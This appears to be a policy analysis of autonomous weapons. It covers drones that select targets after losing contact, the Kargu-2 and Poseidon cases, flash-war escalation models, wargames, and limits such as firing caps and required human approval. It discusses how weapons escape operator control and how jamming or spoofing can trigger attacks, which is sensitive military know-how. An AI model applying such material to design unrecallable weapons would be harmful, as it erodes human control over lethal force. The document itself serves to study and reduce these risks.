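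Russia has also extended its communication links with its drones. Its Shahed drones were designed to fly to preset coordinates, but *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports that, in April 2026, a Ukrainian air force spokesman said operators had steered some of them at cars and mobile air-defence teams. UNITED24 Media reports that drones relaying signals to each other let an operator in Russia direct an attack on the home of Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare. The link would have let the operator call off the attack, but the operator used it to aim at a family's house.

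Autonomy can reduce the number of operators needed as well as counter jamming. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and hopes that one person will be able to run several drones at once, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. Ukraine would still have this reason to add autonomy if its communication links could not be jammed.

### Homing on a chosen target or choosing a new one

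A drone that hits the truck its pilot marked is still semi-autonomous, even if it has lost contact, while one that searches the area and selects a truck itself is an autonomous weapon. The two can look identical, and Altmann and Sauer point out that the only difference may be a checkbox in the software.

An operator may mark a truck that then passes behind trees. If the software locks on to a similar truck on the other side, the drone has in effect chosen a new target. An assessor should ask how long the software keeps searching after it loses sight of the target, and how far from the target's last position it searches.

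Accounts differ on how much of the targeting Ukraine's drones do without people. Zhluktenko says that people remain significantly involved in every system in use, especially in selecting targets. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots fly the drones by hand until software steers the last part, and doubts that full autonomy would be militarily desirable. But according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry has described long-range drones that take over navigation and targeting once they reach a designated grid, where they recognise military equipment and mark a target automatically. The ministry does not mention anyone approving the marked target. If nobody does, these drones are autonomous weapons, much like Harpy except that they find targets with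 a camera instead of a radar seeker.

In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia on trucks to attack several air bases, in an operation called Spiderweb. The attack destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft, including some of Russia's most advanced bombers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Dnes.bg reports that, according to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically when the drones found their targets. People had chosen the air bases, so it is unclear how much the drones decided themselves. But Russia's long-range bombers can carry nuclear weapons, and by Ukraine's account, operators could no longer recall at least some of the drones that attacked them.

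The evidence about Russian drones is also incomplete. In autumn 2025 Beskrestnov examined a captured drone that neither sent nor received signals and could find targets by itself, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The lack of a radio shows that nobody could steer the drone, but it doesn't show that the drone could find targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either. Stepanenko describes another Russian type that selects and attacks targets without an operator's authorisation. It was reportedly launched 30 to 50 times a day in test groups of two to six, but this account rests largely on a Ukrainian expert's observations.

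Both armies probably use some drones that choose their own targets, but these seem to be a small minority. Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from another Washington think tank. The Ukrainian company DevDroid told the BBC that its machine guns can detect and track people but have no automatic firing option, because the software might mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 km on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

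### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The dispute over the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, shows how hard it is to establish afterwards whether a weapon selected its own target. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, during fighting in Libya the year before, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel added that these weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

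The panel's wording does not establish that an autonomous weapon attacked people, although many news reports took it to mean that one had done so for the first time. The "or" leaves open which weapons made which attacks, and the panel's phrase for the attacks, "remotely engaged", suggests that people may have been controlling some of them. The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do without a link, but did not identify an attack in which it had lacked one. STM, the manufacturer, denied that the munition attacks without an operator's order. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) quotes the passage and says only that autonomous weapons "may" have been used.

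The manufacturer has an interest in its denial, and the operators could have used the munition in a way its maker did not advertise. Without a record of the munition's settings, its video and any commands it received, neither side can prove its case. Wreckage can show which munition exploded, but usually not who or what selected the target.

### Poseidon and the undersea case

In November 2015 Russian television showed a slide describing a nuclear-powered torpedo with a large nuclear warhead, then called Status-6 and now Poseidon. The slide gave a range of up to 10,000 km, a depth of up to 1,000 metres and a speed of up to 185 km/h, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). Geist and Lohn suggest, though, that the torpedo might cross the ocean at about 100 km/h. They say it would need enough autonomy to get past anti-submarine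 defences, because communication under water is so difficult.

At 100 km/h, Poseidon would take just over four days to travel 10,000 km. In that time, leaders could discover that a warning had been false or agree a ceasefire, but they might have no way to contact the torpedo. If they made peace 24 hours after launch, it would still have 7,600 km to go. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it lands within about half an hour.

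Permission that expires unless operators renew it would fix this, but it would also undermine Poseidon's purpose. Russia designed the weapon to retaliate after an American first strike, when there might be nobody left to renew the permission. The same conflict may arise with any weapon meant to work after its owner's command system has failed.

Poseidon does not obviously count as an autonomous weapon, because people would choose the coastal target before launch. Geist and Lohn trace it to Russian fears about American missile defences and strikes on Russia's nuclear forces. Its effect on stability is disputed. Like the Perimeter system, it might reduce the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, but Geist and Lohn caution that unfamiliar weapons of this kind could prove less stable than the Cold War arrangements they replace.

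### How lost contact can widen a conflict

Fighting can continue after a ceasefire because some combatants have not heard about it. In June 1865, more than two months after General Lee's surrender, the Confederate warship *Shenandoah* was still capturing American whaling ships in the Bering Sea. Its captain stopped in August, when the crew of a British ship convinced him that the war was over. An autonomous weapon out of contact with its operators could not be stopped this way.

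Suppose a navy has 20 armed undersea vehicles at sea when its government agrees to a ceasefire. Each vehicle attempts contact once a day, and one attempt in ten fails. The chance that all 20 have received the order is 12% after one day, 82% after two and 98% after three. The government could delay the ceasefire for three days, or warn the other side that some of its weapons might still attack. If each vehicle's permission to attack lasted only a day unless renewed, all of them would stop within a day even without receiving the order. But on a normal day, about two of the 20 would be idle because they had missed a contact.

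Jamming creates a different danger if a weapon is programmed to search for targets after losing contact with its operators. During a crisis, a state might jam the area around an airbase to blind surveillance drones, expecting them to return to base. If an armed drone instead searches for radars to attack, the jamming has caused an attack it was meant to prevent. For the state that jammed, this would be inadvertent escalation, and the drone's owner may not have wanted an attack either. Announcing the drone's behaviour in advance would reduce the chance of surprise, but the other side might take the announcement as a threat.

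A satellite outage could have the same effect with no opponent involved, and on every drone that depends on the network at once.

The owner may also be unable to find out what its weapon did. Suppose a frigate sinks near the last known position of an armed undersea vehicle that has been out of contact for a day. The vehicle's owner cannot honestly confirm or deny responsibility. Kyiv calmed the Baltic governments partly by quickly admitting that stray drones were its own, which a government can do only if it knows what happened. If the owner denies the attack and divers later recover pieces of its torpedo, its rivals will have less reason to believe it next time.

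Altmann and Sauer propose fitting weapons with "glass boxes" that record their sensor data and all communication with their operators. They intend the records to show whether a state has complied with a treaty on human control, but a government could also use them to learn what its own weapon had done. A single-use munition would destroy its box when it exploded, but it could send a brief report just before impact. Secrecy would matter little by then because the explosion would reveal the attack anyway, though the same jamming that cut the link to its operators might also block the report.

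### The case for doing without a link

A communications link also creates risks. Altmann and Sauer, who oppose autonomous weapons, acknowledge the argument that weapons without a link are better protected against disruption and hijacking, and they expect radio silence to make such weapons harder to detect. An enemy who hijacked an armed drone could cause escalation by attacking a neutral country with it and leaving the owner to take the blame.

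These arguments apply most strongly to a link that carries continuous video from the weapon and lets operators assign it targets, and much less to a receiver that accepts only an order to stop. Such a receiver does not transmit, so it does not reveal the weapon's position, and an enemy who forged the order could only disarm the weapon. Altmann and Sauer add that a chain of short line-of-sight links can sometimes preserve control without revealing where a weapon is.

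A weapon with no link to its operator can still be deceived in other ways. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian crews have painted zebra-like stripes on vehicles to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. A pilot watching the video might notice that the software had been fooled, but a drone without a link cannot send video.

The military case for doing without a communications link is still strong, as a RAND wargame illustrates. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to portray combat between American and Russian companies of roughly a hundred soldiers each. The Americans had remotely controlled armoured vehicles in one game and fully autonomous ones in the other. The rules allowed for countermeasures such as jamming.

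Compared with both autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated vehicles had clear weaknesses that an enemy could easily exploit. For example, destroying the crewed control vehicle also disabled the machines it controlled, according to Keller (2021), in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks*. That weakness would remain even if nobody could jam the link.

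The result is only suggestive, because there were only two games and the researchers set the autonomous vehicles' performance in the rules. The games also began with the two sides already at war, so they did not test whether either kind of vehicle would make a war more likely.

They did find, however, that players used the robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance, and often openly as bait. Bait can make an enemy reveal its guns during a war without endangering a crew, but using it in a standoff where nobody has yet fired gives the other side a reason to fire first.

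## When autonomous weapons on opposing sides react to each other

If a drone mistakes a truck for an enemy radar and attacks it, the truck will not shoot back, but another autonomous weapon might. When only one side has autonomous weapons, the number of mistaken attacks depends on those weapons and the objects they meet. When both sides have them, every attack can also trigger fire from the other side's weapons. The outcome then depends on how two sets of software interact, and each side's designers kept their software secret from the other's.

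The extreme case is a flash war, in which automated systems escalate against each other faster than people can intervene. None has happened, so researchers argue from simple models, a few wargames and accidents in financial markets.

### How a false alarm could become a battle

Altmann and Sauer start with a severe political crisis in which both governments fear war is imminent. Each has sent swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their own movements, close to the other's. People can still make decisions that allow a few seconds for communication and a few minutes for thought. Software has to make the faster ones, because a side that waited for its operators could lose its swarm.

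Then one swarm detects something that looks like an attack. Altmann and Sauer suggest that the software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or that a drone on the other side might malfunction or turn unexpectedly. If the swarm's designers feared losing it before it could fire, they may have programmed it to shoot back within a fraction of a second. The other swarm, which had not attacked, returns fire. After the mistaken first shot, both swarms are responding to real attacks, so better target recognition would not end the fighting.

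Neither side can test in advance how its weapons will interact with the enemy's, because neither has the other's software. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that designers have a reason to keep their weapons somewhat unpredictable, since a more adaptable enemy could exploit a perfectly predictable weapon. He also doubts that experience would solve the problem, because what commanders learned from a clash between two systems might not apply to the systems that replace them.

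Swarms could also tempt a government to attack even without a false alarm. They put no crews at risk, small drones are cheap, and defenders would struggle to stop a swarm that came from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer accept that a low price alone does not make a government more likely to use a weapon, but they think these features together would strongly favour whichever side attacked first. Each government would then have to worry that the other also saw an advantage in attacking first.

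Speed removes the time people once had to catch false alarms. During and after the Cold War, warning systems reported nuclear attacks because sunlight reflected off clouds or someone accidentally loaded a training tape. People had at least several minutes to discover the errors. If two swarms are 2 km apart and their missiles fly at 300 metres per second, people have less than seven seconds.

Mobility determines how close the two forces come and in how many places they meet. If the swarms stayed 20 km apart, the same missiles would take 67 seconds to arrive, and many of the drones' sensors would be too far away to detect a glint.

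If a swarm loses contact with its operators, they cannot tell it to stop even when they recognise a false alarm. Links between the drones can also increase the risk, because they can spread one drone's false alarm to all the others. A swarm that has lost contact with its operators but kept its internal links may therefore be more dangerous than one whose drones are all isolated.

Altmann and Sauer limit this argument to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons. If only one side has them, nothing on the other side reacts as fast.

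### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The usual model for a flash war is the "flash crash" in the United States. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate futures and shares respectively.

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that afternoon. A fund manager who wanted to protect an investment started a computer program to sell about $4 billion of E-Minis, contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. That raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

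FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives most of the timeline:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Investors of this kind together sell about 80,000, while similar investors buy only about 50,000. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stops E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
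| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices stabilise and then start to recover. |
| From about 2:45 | Buyers also disappear from the markets in many individual shares. |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling. |

The program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, so the pause had not removed the cause of the fall in prices. Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes the regulators' explanation that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. A short pause in automatic return fire might similarly end a clash before anyone knew what had started it.

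However, the pause covered only one market. Some individual shares traded for as little as one cent, at placeholder prices that dealers had not expected anyone to accept. Regulators and exchanges later introduced pauses for individual shares as well. Similarly, stopping the drones over one strait would do little to stop submarines already reacting to the same clash elsewhere.

Drum (2010) found it unsettling that nobody had manipulated the market, since regulators can at least try to police manipulation. An ordinary, if aggressive, order had been enough to trigger the crash. Autonomous weapons might likewise escalate a conflict after a routine manoeuvre, without any malfunction or hostile plan.

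Markets are a poor guide to war in other respects. An exchange has authority over its buyers and sellers, but Altmann and Sauer concede that no such authority exists between states, which would have to agree on a pause themselves. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, which is impossible with the sinking of a ship. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, whose buying can slow the fall, and nothing comparable slows a growing battle. However, weapons run out of ammunition, while trading programs can place orders almost without limit.

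The crash is good evidence that fast automated systems can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it doesn't show how often weapons would do the same.

Automated systems that react to each other can escalate even when they act slowly. By April 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers had raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million by reacting to each other. The price rose for weeks because nobody was watching, until one of the sellers noticed and intervened.

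### When an exchange dies out and when it grows

A simple model shows what makes the difference. Suppose each attack provokes, on average, a certain number of attacks in reply. That number is roughly:

**Replies per attack = weapons that notice × chance that each one fires back × shots each then fires**

If ten opposing weapons notice an attack and each has a 5% chance of firing back once, the attack provokes 0.5 replies on average. If the two forces move closer together, so that 30 weapons notice, the average rises to 1.5.

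The table starts with one mistaken shot and assumes that each round of replies takes five seconds, so 12 rounds take a minute. It does not account for ammunition.

| Replies per attack | Total attacks after one minute | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | The exchange is practically over |
| 0.9 | 7 | It fades slowly, after about 10 attacks in all |
| 1 | 13 | It continues at the same rate |
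| 1.5 | 387 | It keeps growing |

An exchange of attacks ends on its own if each attack triggers fewer than one reply on average, but above that threshold someone or something has to stop it.

Speed determines how large a growing exchange becomes before people can act, although it does not appear in the formula. If each round took 30 seconds instead of five, an exchange with 1.5 replies per attack would produce only about five attacks in the first minute. Speed can also raise the number of replies indirectly, because software that must reply within half a second has less time to check whether a reply is justified.

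One side can keep the exchange below the threshold even if the other is aggressive. Suppose one side's weapons answer each attack with two, while the other side's answer with 0.4 on average. The exchange dies out because the product of the two numbers is 0.8, which is below one. If the aggressive side fires the first shot by mistake, there will be about seven attacks in total. If both sides answered each attack with two, the number of attacks would grow fourfold each time the exchange went back and forth.

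A navy whose drones had been through three harmless clashes might wrongly conclude that its settings were safe. In the model, if each attack draws 1.5 replies on average, with the number varying at random, about 42% of first shots still lead to an exchange that dies out by itself. Three incidents in a row would all die out about 7% of the time.

### Objections to the idea of a flash war

Travel time and ammunition limit how fast and how far autonomous weapons can escalate a conflict. Suppose each side in the example has 50 drones with two missiles each. An exchange with 1.5 replies per attack would use up all 200 missiles in just under a minute, or end sooner if the drones destroyed each other first. The fighting could not spread quickly to another region, because a drone flying at 150 km/h needs 40 minutes to cover 100 km. These limits make it very unlikely that autonomous weapons could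 fight a large war in seconds, but a serious battle could still end before either government hears about it.

Leaders would have to send more forces and choose new targets to turn that battle into a wider war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says it is unlikely that any senior leader would leave all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, although it does not rule out flash wars. It adds that nobody has properly tested the claims about escalation, which rest on literature reviews, invented scenarios and wargames meant to provide perspective.

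Leaders might even welcome the chance to blame a machine. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery that shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying several prominent politicians through Turkish airspace. Russia says the battery's autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can verify this. Turkey asks for American military action under the NATO treaty. The United States does not want to attack Russia, so it treats the shooting as a possible accident and calls for inspections and the withdrawal of air defences from the area. Russia's claim gives a government that wants to avoid war a respectable reason to do so. A government that wanted to retaliate, or felt it had to, could still hold Russia responsible, much as Iran's leaders rejected the American explanation in 1988.

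In another of Leys's scenarios, an American fighter patrols a disputed zone in the South China Sea with four autonomous drones. A Chinese drone flies so close that one of the American drones classifies it as a danger to the pilot and rams it. Nobody dies, so neither government faces much public pressure to retaliate, but both send more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes, much as Lin-Greenberg did about drones, that autonomous weapons may make such crises more likely but less dangerous. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. They expect more low-intensity conflicts between comparable powers, any of which could grow into a broader war.

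The need for political decisions is a strong reason to doubt that machines would fight a war from start to finish. But governments also react to each other, and their reactions can exceed the threshold of one reply per attack over days instead of seconds. If every clash leads each side to send more patrols, and those patrols cause more than one further clash, the crisis will grow even though people make every important decision.

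Some supporters of military AI share this concern. According to the Arms Control Association, a US commission that wanted the armed forces to be ready for military AI by 2025 warned that unchecked global use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation and crisis instability.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to play out such a crisis. The game was set in a future East Asia dominated by China, which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance. All the countries had AI and autonomous systems. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (RAND, 2020), an interview, lead author Yuna Wong said the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

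The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, describes how the game unfolded:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supported China's decisions. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defences on their warships to fully autonomous. China only watched.
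3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game.
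7. China fired missiles at both fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew beyond missile range, and China declared victory.

The game stopped there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The sequence of events in the game fits Wong's description better than RAND's finding. The Foundation attributes the escalation mainly to the puzzling blockade and to a belief that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. People probably had time to think about sinking the submarine, and the fully autonomous missile defences provoked no reaction when the allies switched them on. The game is therefore stronger evidence that people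 misjudge crises involving machines than that machines will fight a battle in seconds.

It also shows how quickly a contest between machines can lead to human deaths. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". Lin-Greenberg's teams similarly distinguished between losing a drone and losing a crew.

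RAND concluded from the game that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces exposed to attack are uncrewed, because people can hold back and losing machines matters less than losing people. The American and Japanese forces were closer to this arrangement. RAND considers escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed, which was more often the case on China's side. But the more cautious arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting while China chose when to escalate. A military that expects to lose the initiative in this way will find it hard to accept restraint.

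RAND calls the report exploratory. An exploratory game can reveal a sequence of events that nobody had thought of, and Wong cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that people cannot list things that have not occurred to them. But the game cannot show how likely that sequence is. Even if such a crisis led to a missile attack on a fleet only once in 20 times, a single game could end that way. War on the Rocks contrasts exploratory games with analytic ones, whose designers control the variables and run the game often enough for statistical tests. To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to run RAND's scenario many times, with autonomous forces in some games and ordinary forces in others.

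### Using autonomy settings as signals

Players in RAND's game set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. A fleet that switches its missile defences to fully autonomous signals to the other side that it will respond immediately to an attack, whatever its officers might prefer at the last moment.

A threat works only if the other side believes it, and one that depends on a software setting is as hard to verify as a promise of restraint. The threat becomes more convincing if the owner really gives up the ability to intervene, but this also makes a mistake harder to stop.

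Leys gives an extreme example of this, set on the border between North and South Korea. The United States is considering replacing its soldiers there with robotic sentries. The soldiers are too few to stop an invasion, but their deaths would put Washington under enormous pressure to join the war. Losing some sentries would not create that pressure. To restore the threat, the United States could program weapons to strike North Korea if enough of its troops crossed the border, and to cut off contact with American commanders once a strike was triggered. South Korea could then trust that Washington would not call the weapons off. But a software fault or a large military exercise might also start a war that nobody could call off.

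RAND's findings partly support Leys. The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. But it also suggested that others may not see replacing crewed forces as a sign of weaker commitment, so South Korea might not have had the problem that the dangerous remedy would address.

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. If a captain turned away from a rival fleet as a conciliatory gesture, an officer on the other side might understand it, but software that uses only range, speed and radar emissions might treat the turn as preparation for an attack or ignore it. An exercise could test this by having one side make a few obvious gestures of restraint and recording whether the other side's weapons become less likely to fire.

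### Not knowing how a rival uses AI

CSIS ran two tabletop exercises in 2023 to examine how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. One group received an intelligence estimate of how much Purple State used AI, while the other group did not know.

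The organisers had decided Purple State's moves in advance. In the first round, the players responded to a crisis. Before the second, Purple State struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four advisers from Green State. Before the third, it attacked both countries much more widely, and its targets included Green State's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures they chose, how forceful their first response was, which parts of Purple State's military network they wanted to attack, or how they judged the nuclear risk. The exception was the third round, when players who knew about Purple State's AI preferred limited strikes, while those who did not know chose stronger conventional attacks, hoping to make Purple State back down.

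CSIS says the results run counter to the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the experiment could not test that view because both groups faced a rival with AI. The study was also small. If 40% of one population and 60% of another would choose a certain response, a comparison of groups this size would miss the difference about four times in five. With six comparisons at the usual significance threshold, there is also roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The finding that uninformed players attacked more strongly is therefore plausible but needs to be replicated.

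If the finding holds, secrecy about autonomous weapons is risky, because a government that does not know whether a rival's drones will fire without permission may assume that they will, and hit them harder and earlier. The study supports this only indirectly, because it concerned AI throughout a government and no weapons reacted to each other in the game.

In two other wargames, CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution examined how American uncrewed vehicles could avoid collisions and escalation with Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, the experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their drones even if China refuses to do the same or promises to and breaks its word. The feedback model partly supports this. If China's weapons answered each attack with two, American weapons could keep the exchange from growing by answering each attack with fewer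 than 0.5 on average. If China's weapons answered with ten, American weapons would have to stay below 0.1, which their commanders might consider too close to not defending themselves.

The Atlantic Council's Aquatic Tiger game examined how useful long-range autonomous underwater vehicles would be in a conflict over Taiwan. They seemed useful for surveillance before a war, for dealing with mines and for swarming attacks in narrow passages, but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. According to the game, they would contribute most if the United States deployed them in large numbers and planned well ahead. The game did not measure escalation, but following its advice could put many vehicles into narrow waters before the fighting began, which is close to the crisis that Altmann and Sauer describe.

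### From conventional fighting to nuclear risk

Autonomous weapons could bring a conventional war closer to nuclear use by threatening the forces that a country relies on for retaliation. Altmann and Sauer point out that small drones could damage antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces need. Even if the attacker did not intend to disarm its rival and doubted that it could, the possibility would make both sides more nervous, as the threat to missile submarines does. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a similar warning from a group that RAND convened.

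Trying to slow a rival down could also escalate the conflict. In the CSIS games, players who knew how Purple State used AI discussed attacking its decision-making systems, partly to give people time to respond and to prevent retaliation at machine speed. CSIS warns that such attacks must not blind a nuclear power so thoroughly that they trigger an automatic retaliation system like the Soviet Union's. Some players also worried that an attack on a rival's communications would cut its software off from new information and make the software's advice worse.

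A conventional war may also last longer if one side cannot stop its own weapons. In Leys's last scenario, an autonomous American aircraft identifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both systems and their records, so neither government can find out why it happened. In the war that follows, each side destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but an American submersible that has not received the news sinks a Chinese cruiser. The United States admits that it cannot recall its submersibles, and China breaks off the talks. To end a war, each side has to believe that the other will stop if it does, and the United States can no longer promise that. The longer two nuclear powers fight, the more chances there are for one of them to consider using nuclear weapons.

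Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on this kind of stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, because a government that is confident its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has less reason to take risks with automation. He thinks North Korea, and even Pakistan, may find automation more tempting than the United States does.

Better surveillance drones could frighten a government that has few mobile missile launchers but barely affect one that has many. Suppose the drones give an attacker a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. A country with 20 launchers would have about a 12% chance of losing them all. For a country with 200, the chance would be less than one in a billion, and about 20 launchers would probably survive.

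Horowitz doubts that an attacker could soon track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved. He also notes that nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles that could stay at sea or in the air for months might strengthen a small country's second-strike capability, although most governments would not want to lose control over them.

The danger may also change over time. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it accurately only with experience. He sees the greatest risk early on, when enthusiasm is strong enough to get a system into service but engineers have not yet solved its safety problems. A country that doubts its second-strike capability may be unwilling to wait until they do.

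His argument explains the last step to nuclear war better than the earlier ones. Two countries with secure nuclear forces could still have a clash between drones that escalates out of control. They might take more risks with conventional weapons because neither expects the other to use nuclear weapons, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. A secure deterrent also helps only if the government knows it is secure. During a fast conventional war, a leader who has lost contact with some launchers may not know whether the enemy has destroyed them or just jammed their radios.

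## Choosing limits and safeguards

Some limits on a weapon achieve little unless another limit is in place too. The drone from the damage estimate carries four missiles, can attack once a minute and, after its software fails, mistakes 20 objects an hour for targets. Suppose its operators need two hours to stop it. The formula used earlier gives the effect of several changes:

| Change | Wrong attacks per drone |
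| --- | --- |
| None | 4 |
| One attack every 30 minutes at most | 4 |
| A stricter target description that removes 90% of wrong matches | 4 |
| Only one missile on board | 1 |
| Operators can stop the drone within 6 minutes | 2 |
| Stricter description, and operators can stop the drone within 6 minutes | 0.2 |

The drone has time for four attacks in two hours even at the slower rate, and it still meets four wrong objects that fit the stricter description. The stricter description becomes valuable once operators can intervene within six minutes. An assessor should therefore work out what currently limits the damage before paying for a safeguard that changes something else.

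### Caps on shots and rate of fire

A cap on shots limits the damage from an unnoticed fault. The most reliable way to impose one is to load fewer missiles on the drone, because faulty software can fire only what the drone carries. If the drone has to carry more, a person can unlock them one at a time, as long as the lock is separate from the targeting software.

Limiting each drone to one missile would still allow ten drones to make ten wrong attacks. A shared quota of three attacks would require the drones to report every shot to each other, and a drone that had lost contact would not receive the reports showing whether the quota had been used up. Commanders can avoid this problem by arming only three of the ten.

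A cap on the rate of fire helps when operators learn of a fault from the first wrong attack. For example, they might need 20 minutes to stop a drone that carries four missiles. Without a cap, the drone will probably fire the other three in that time. If it can attack only once every 30 minutes, they can stop it before the second attack.

Caps can also keep a clash between two automated forces from growing. In the earlier example, an attack that 30 weapons detected drew 1.5 replies on average. If commanders allow only ten of the 30 to return fire, the average falls to 0.5 and the exchange dies out.

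Caps weaken missile defences most. If a ship may fire 12 interceptors without a person's approval and 20 missiles arrive, at least eight get past the interceptors unless someone lifts the cap in time. An enemy who learned the cap could plan an attack large enough to exceed it. Caps suit armed patrols better, but even a cap of one allows a mistaken attack that may start a war.

### Limits on area, duration and type of target

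These limits reduce the chance that a weapon will meet something it should not attack. In narrow waters, an area limit can leave little room to patrol. The drone that had to stay 51 km from a border would have only 48 km left in a strait 150 km wide with a border on each side. Most of the 51 km margin allows for the 15 minutes its operators need to correct a wrong course. If software turned the drone back automatically, the margin could shrink to a few kilometres.

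An automatic boundary fails if the drone's navigation fails. An enemy who sends the drone false position data can lead it across the border while its software calculates that it is still inside. The drone therefore needs a second way to find its position, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map.

A time limit reduces the chance that an order will go out of date, but it restricts slow weapons the most. An undersea vehicle that moves at 5 km/h needs four days to reach a patrol area 480 km away and four days to return. On a 30-day mission it can patrol for 22 days, but a ten-day limit would leave it only two. Its owner could instead let it travel disarmed and arm it for a fixed period when it arrives. This keeps most of the military value, but the vehicle would stay armed until the period ended, even if governments agreed a ceasefire an hour after it armed itself.

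Limits on target type can be based on an object's behaviour as well as its appearance. For example, a ship's defences might be allowed to fire automatically only at objects approaching faster than 600 metres per second. They would not fire automatically at an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, but nor would they fire at a missile flying at 300. In the earlier time budget, people had 55 seconds to decide about the slower missile and only five to decide about the faster one. The crew could therefore approve shots at slower objects by hand and reserve automatic fire for attacks that are too fast for people to judge.

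A speed rule would not have stopped a Patriot battery from shooting down an American F/A-18 in 2003, because the battery was firing at a ballistic missile that did not exist. Limits on which targets a weapon may attack also fail when a neutral country owns the same equipment as the enemy, or when the enemy disguises its own.

### Required contact and human approval

A weapon that disarms when it loses contact, or when nobody renews its permission to attack, cannot keep fighting after its operators have lost control of it. The military objection is that a communications failure would also disarm weapons that forces still need. This objection is strongest in the Pacific, where, according to War on the Rocks, US forces are preparing to fight without reliable communications.

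Commanders could require autonomous weapons to stay in contact with human operators during a crisis, and drop the requirement once a war has begun. But someone might drop it too early, when tension is high and both sides fear a surprise attack. An assessor should find out who can lift the requirement and whether that person needs a second official's agreement. Even a working link gives no protection if the operators are too busy to monitor the weapons.

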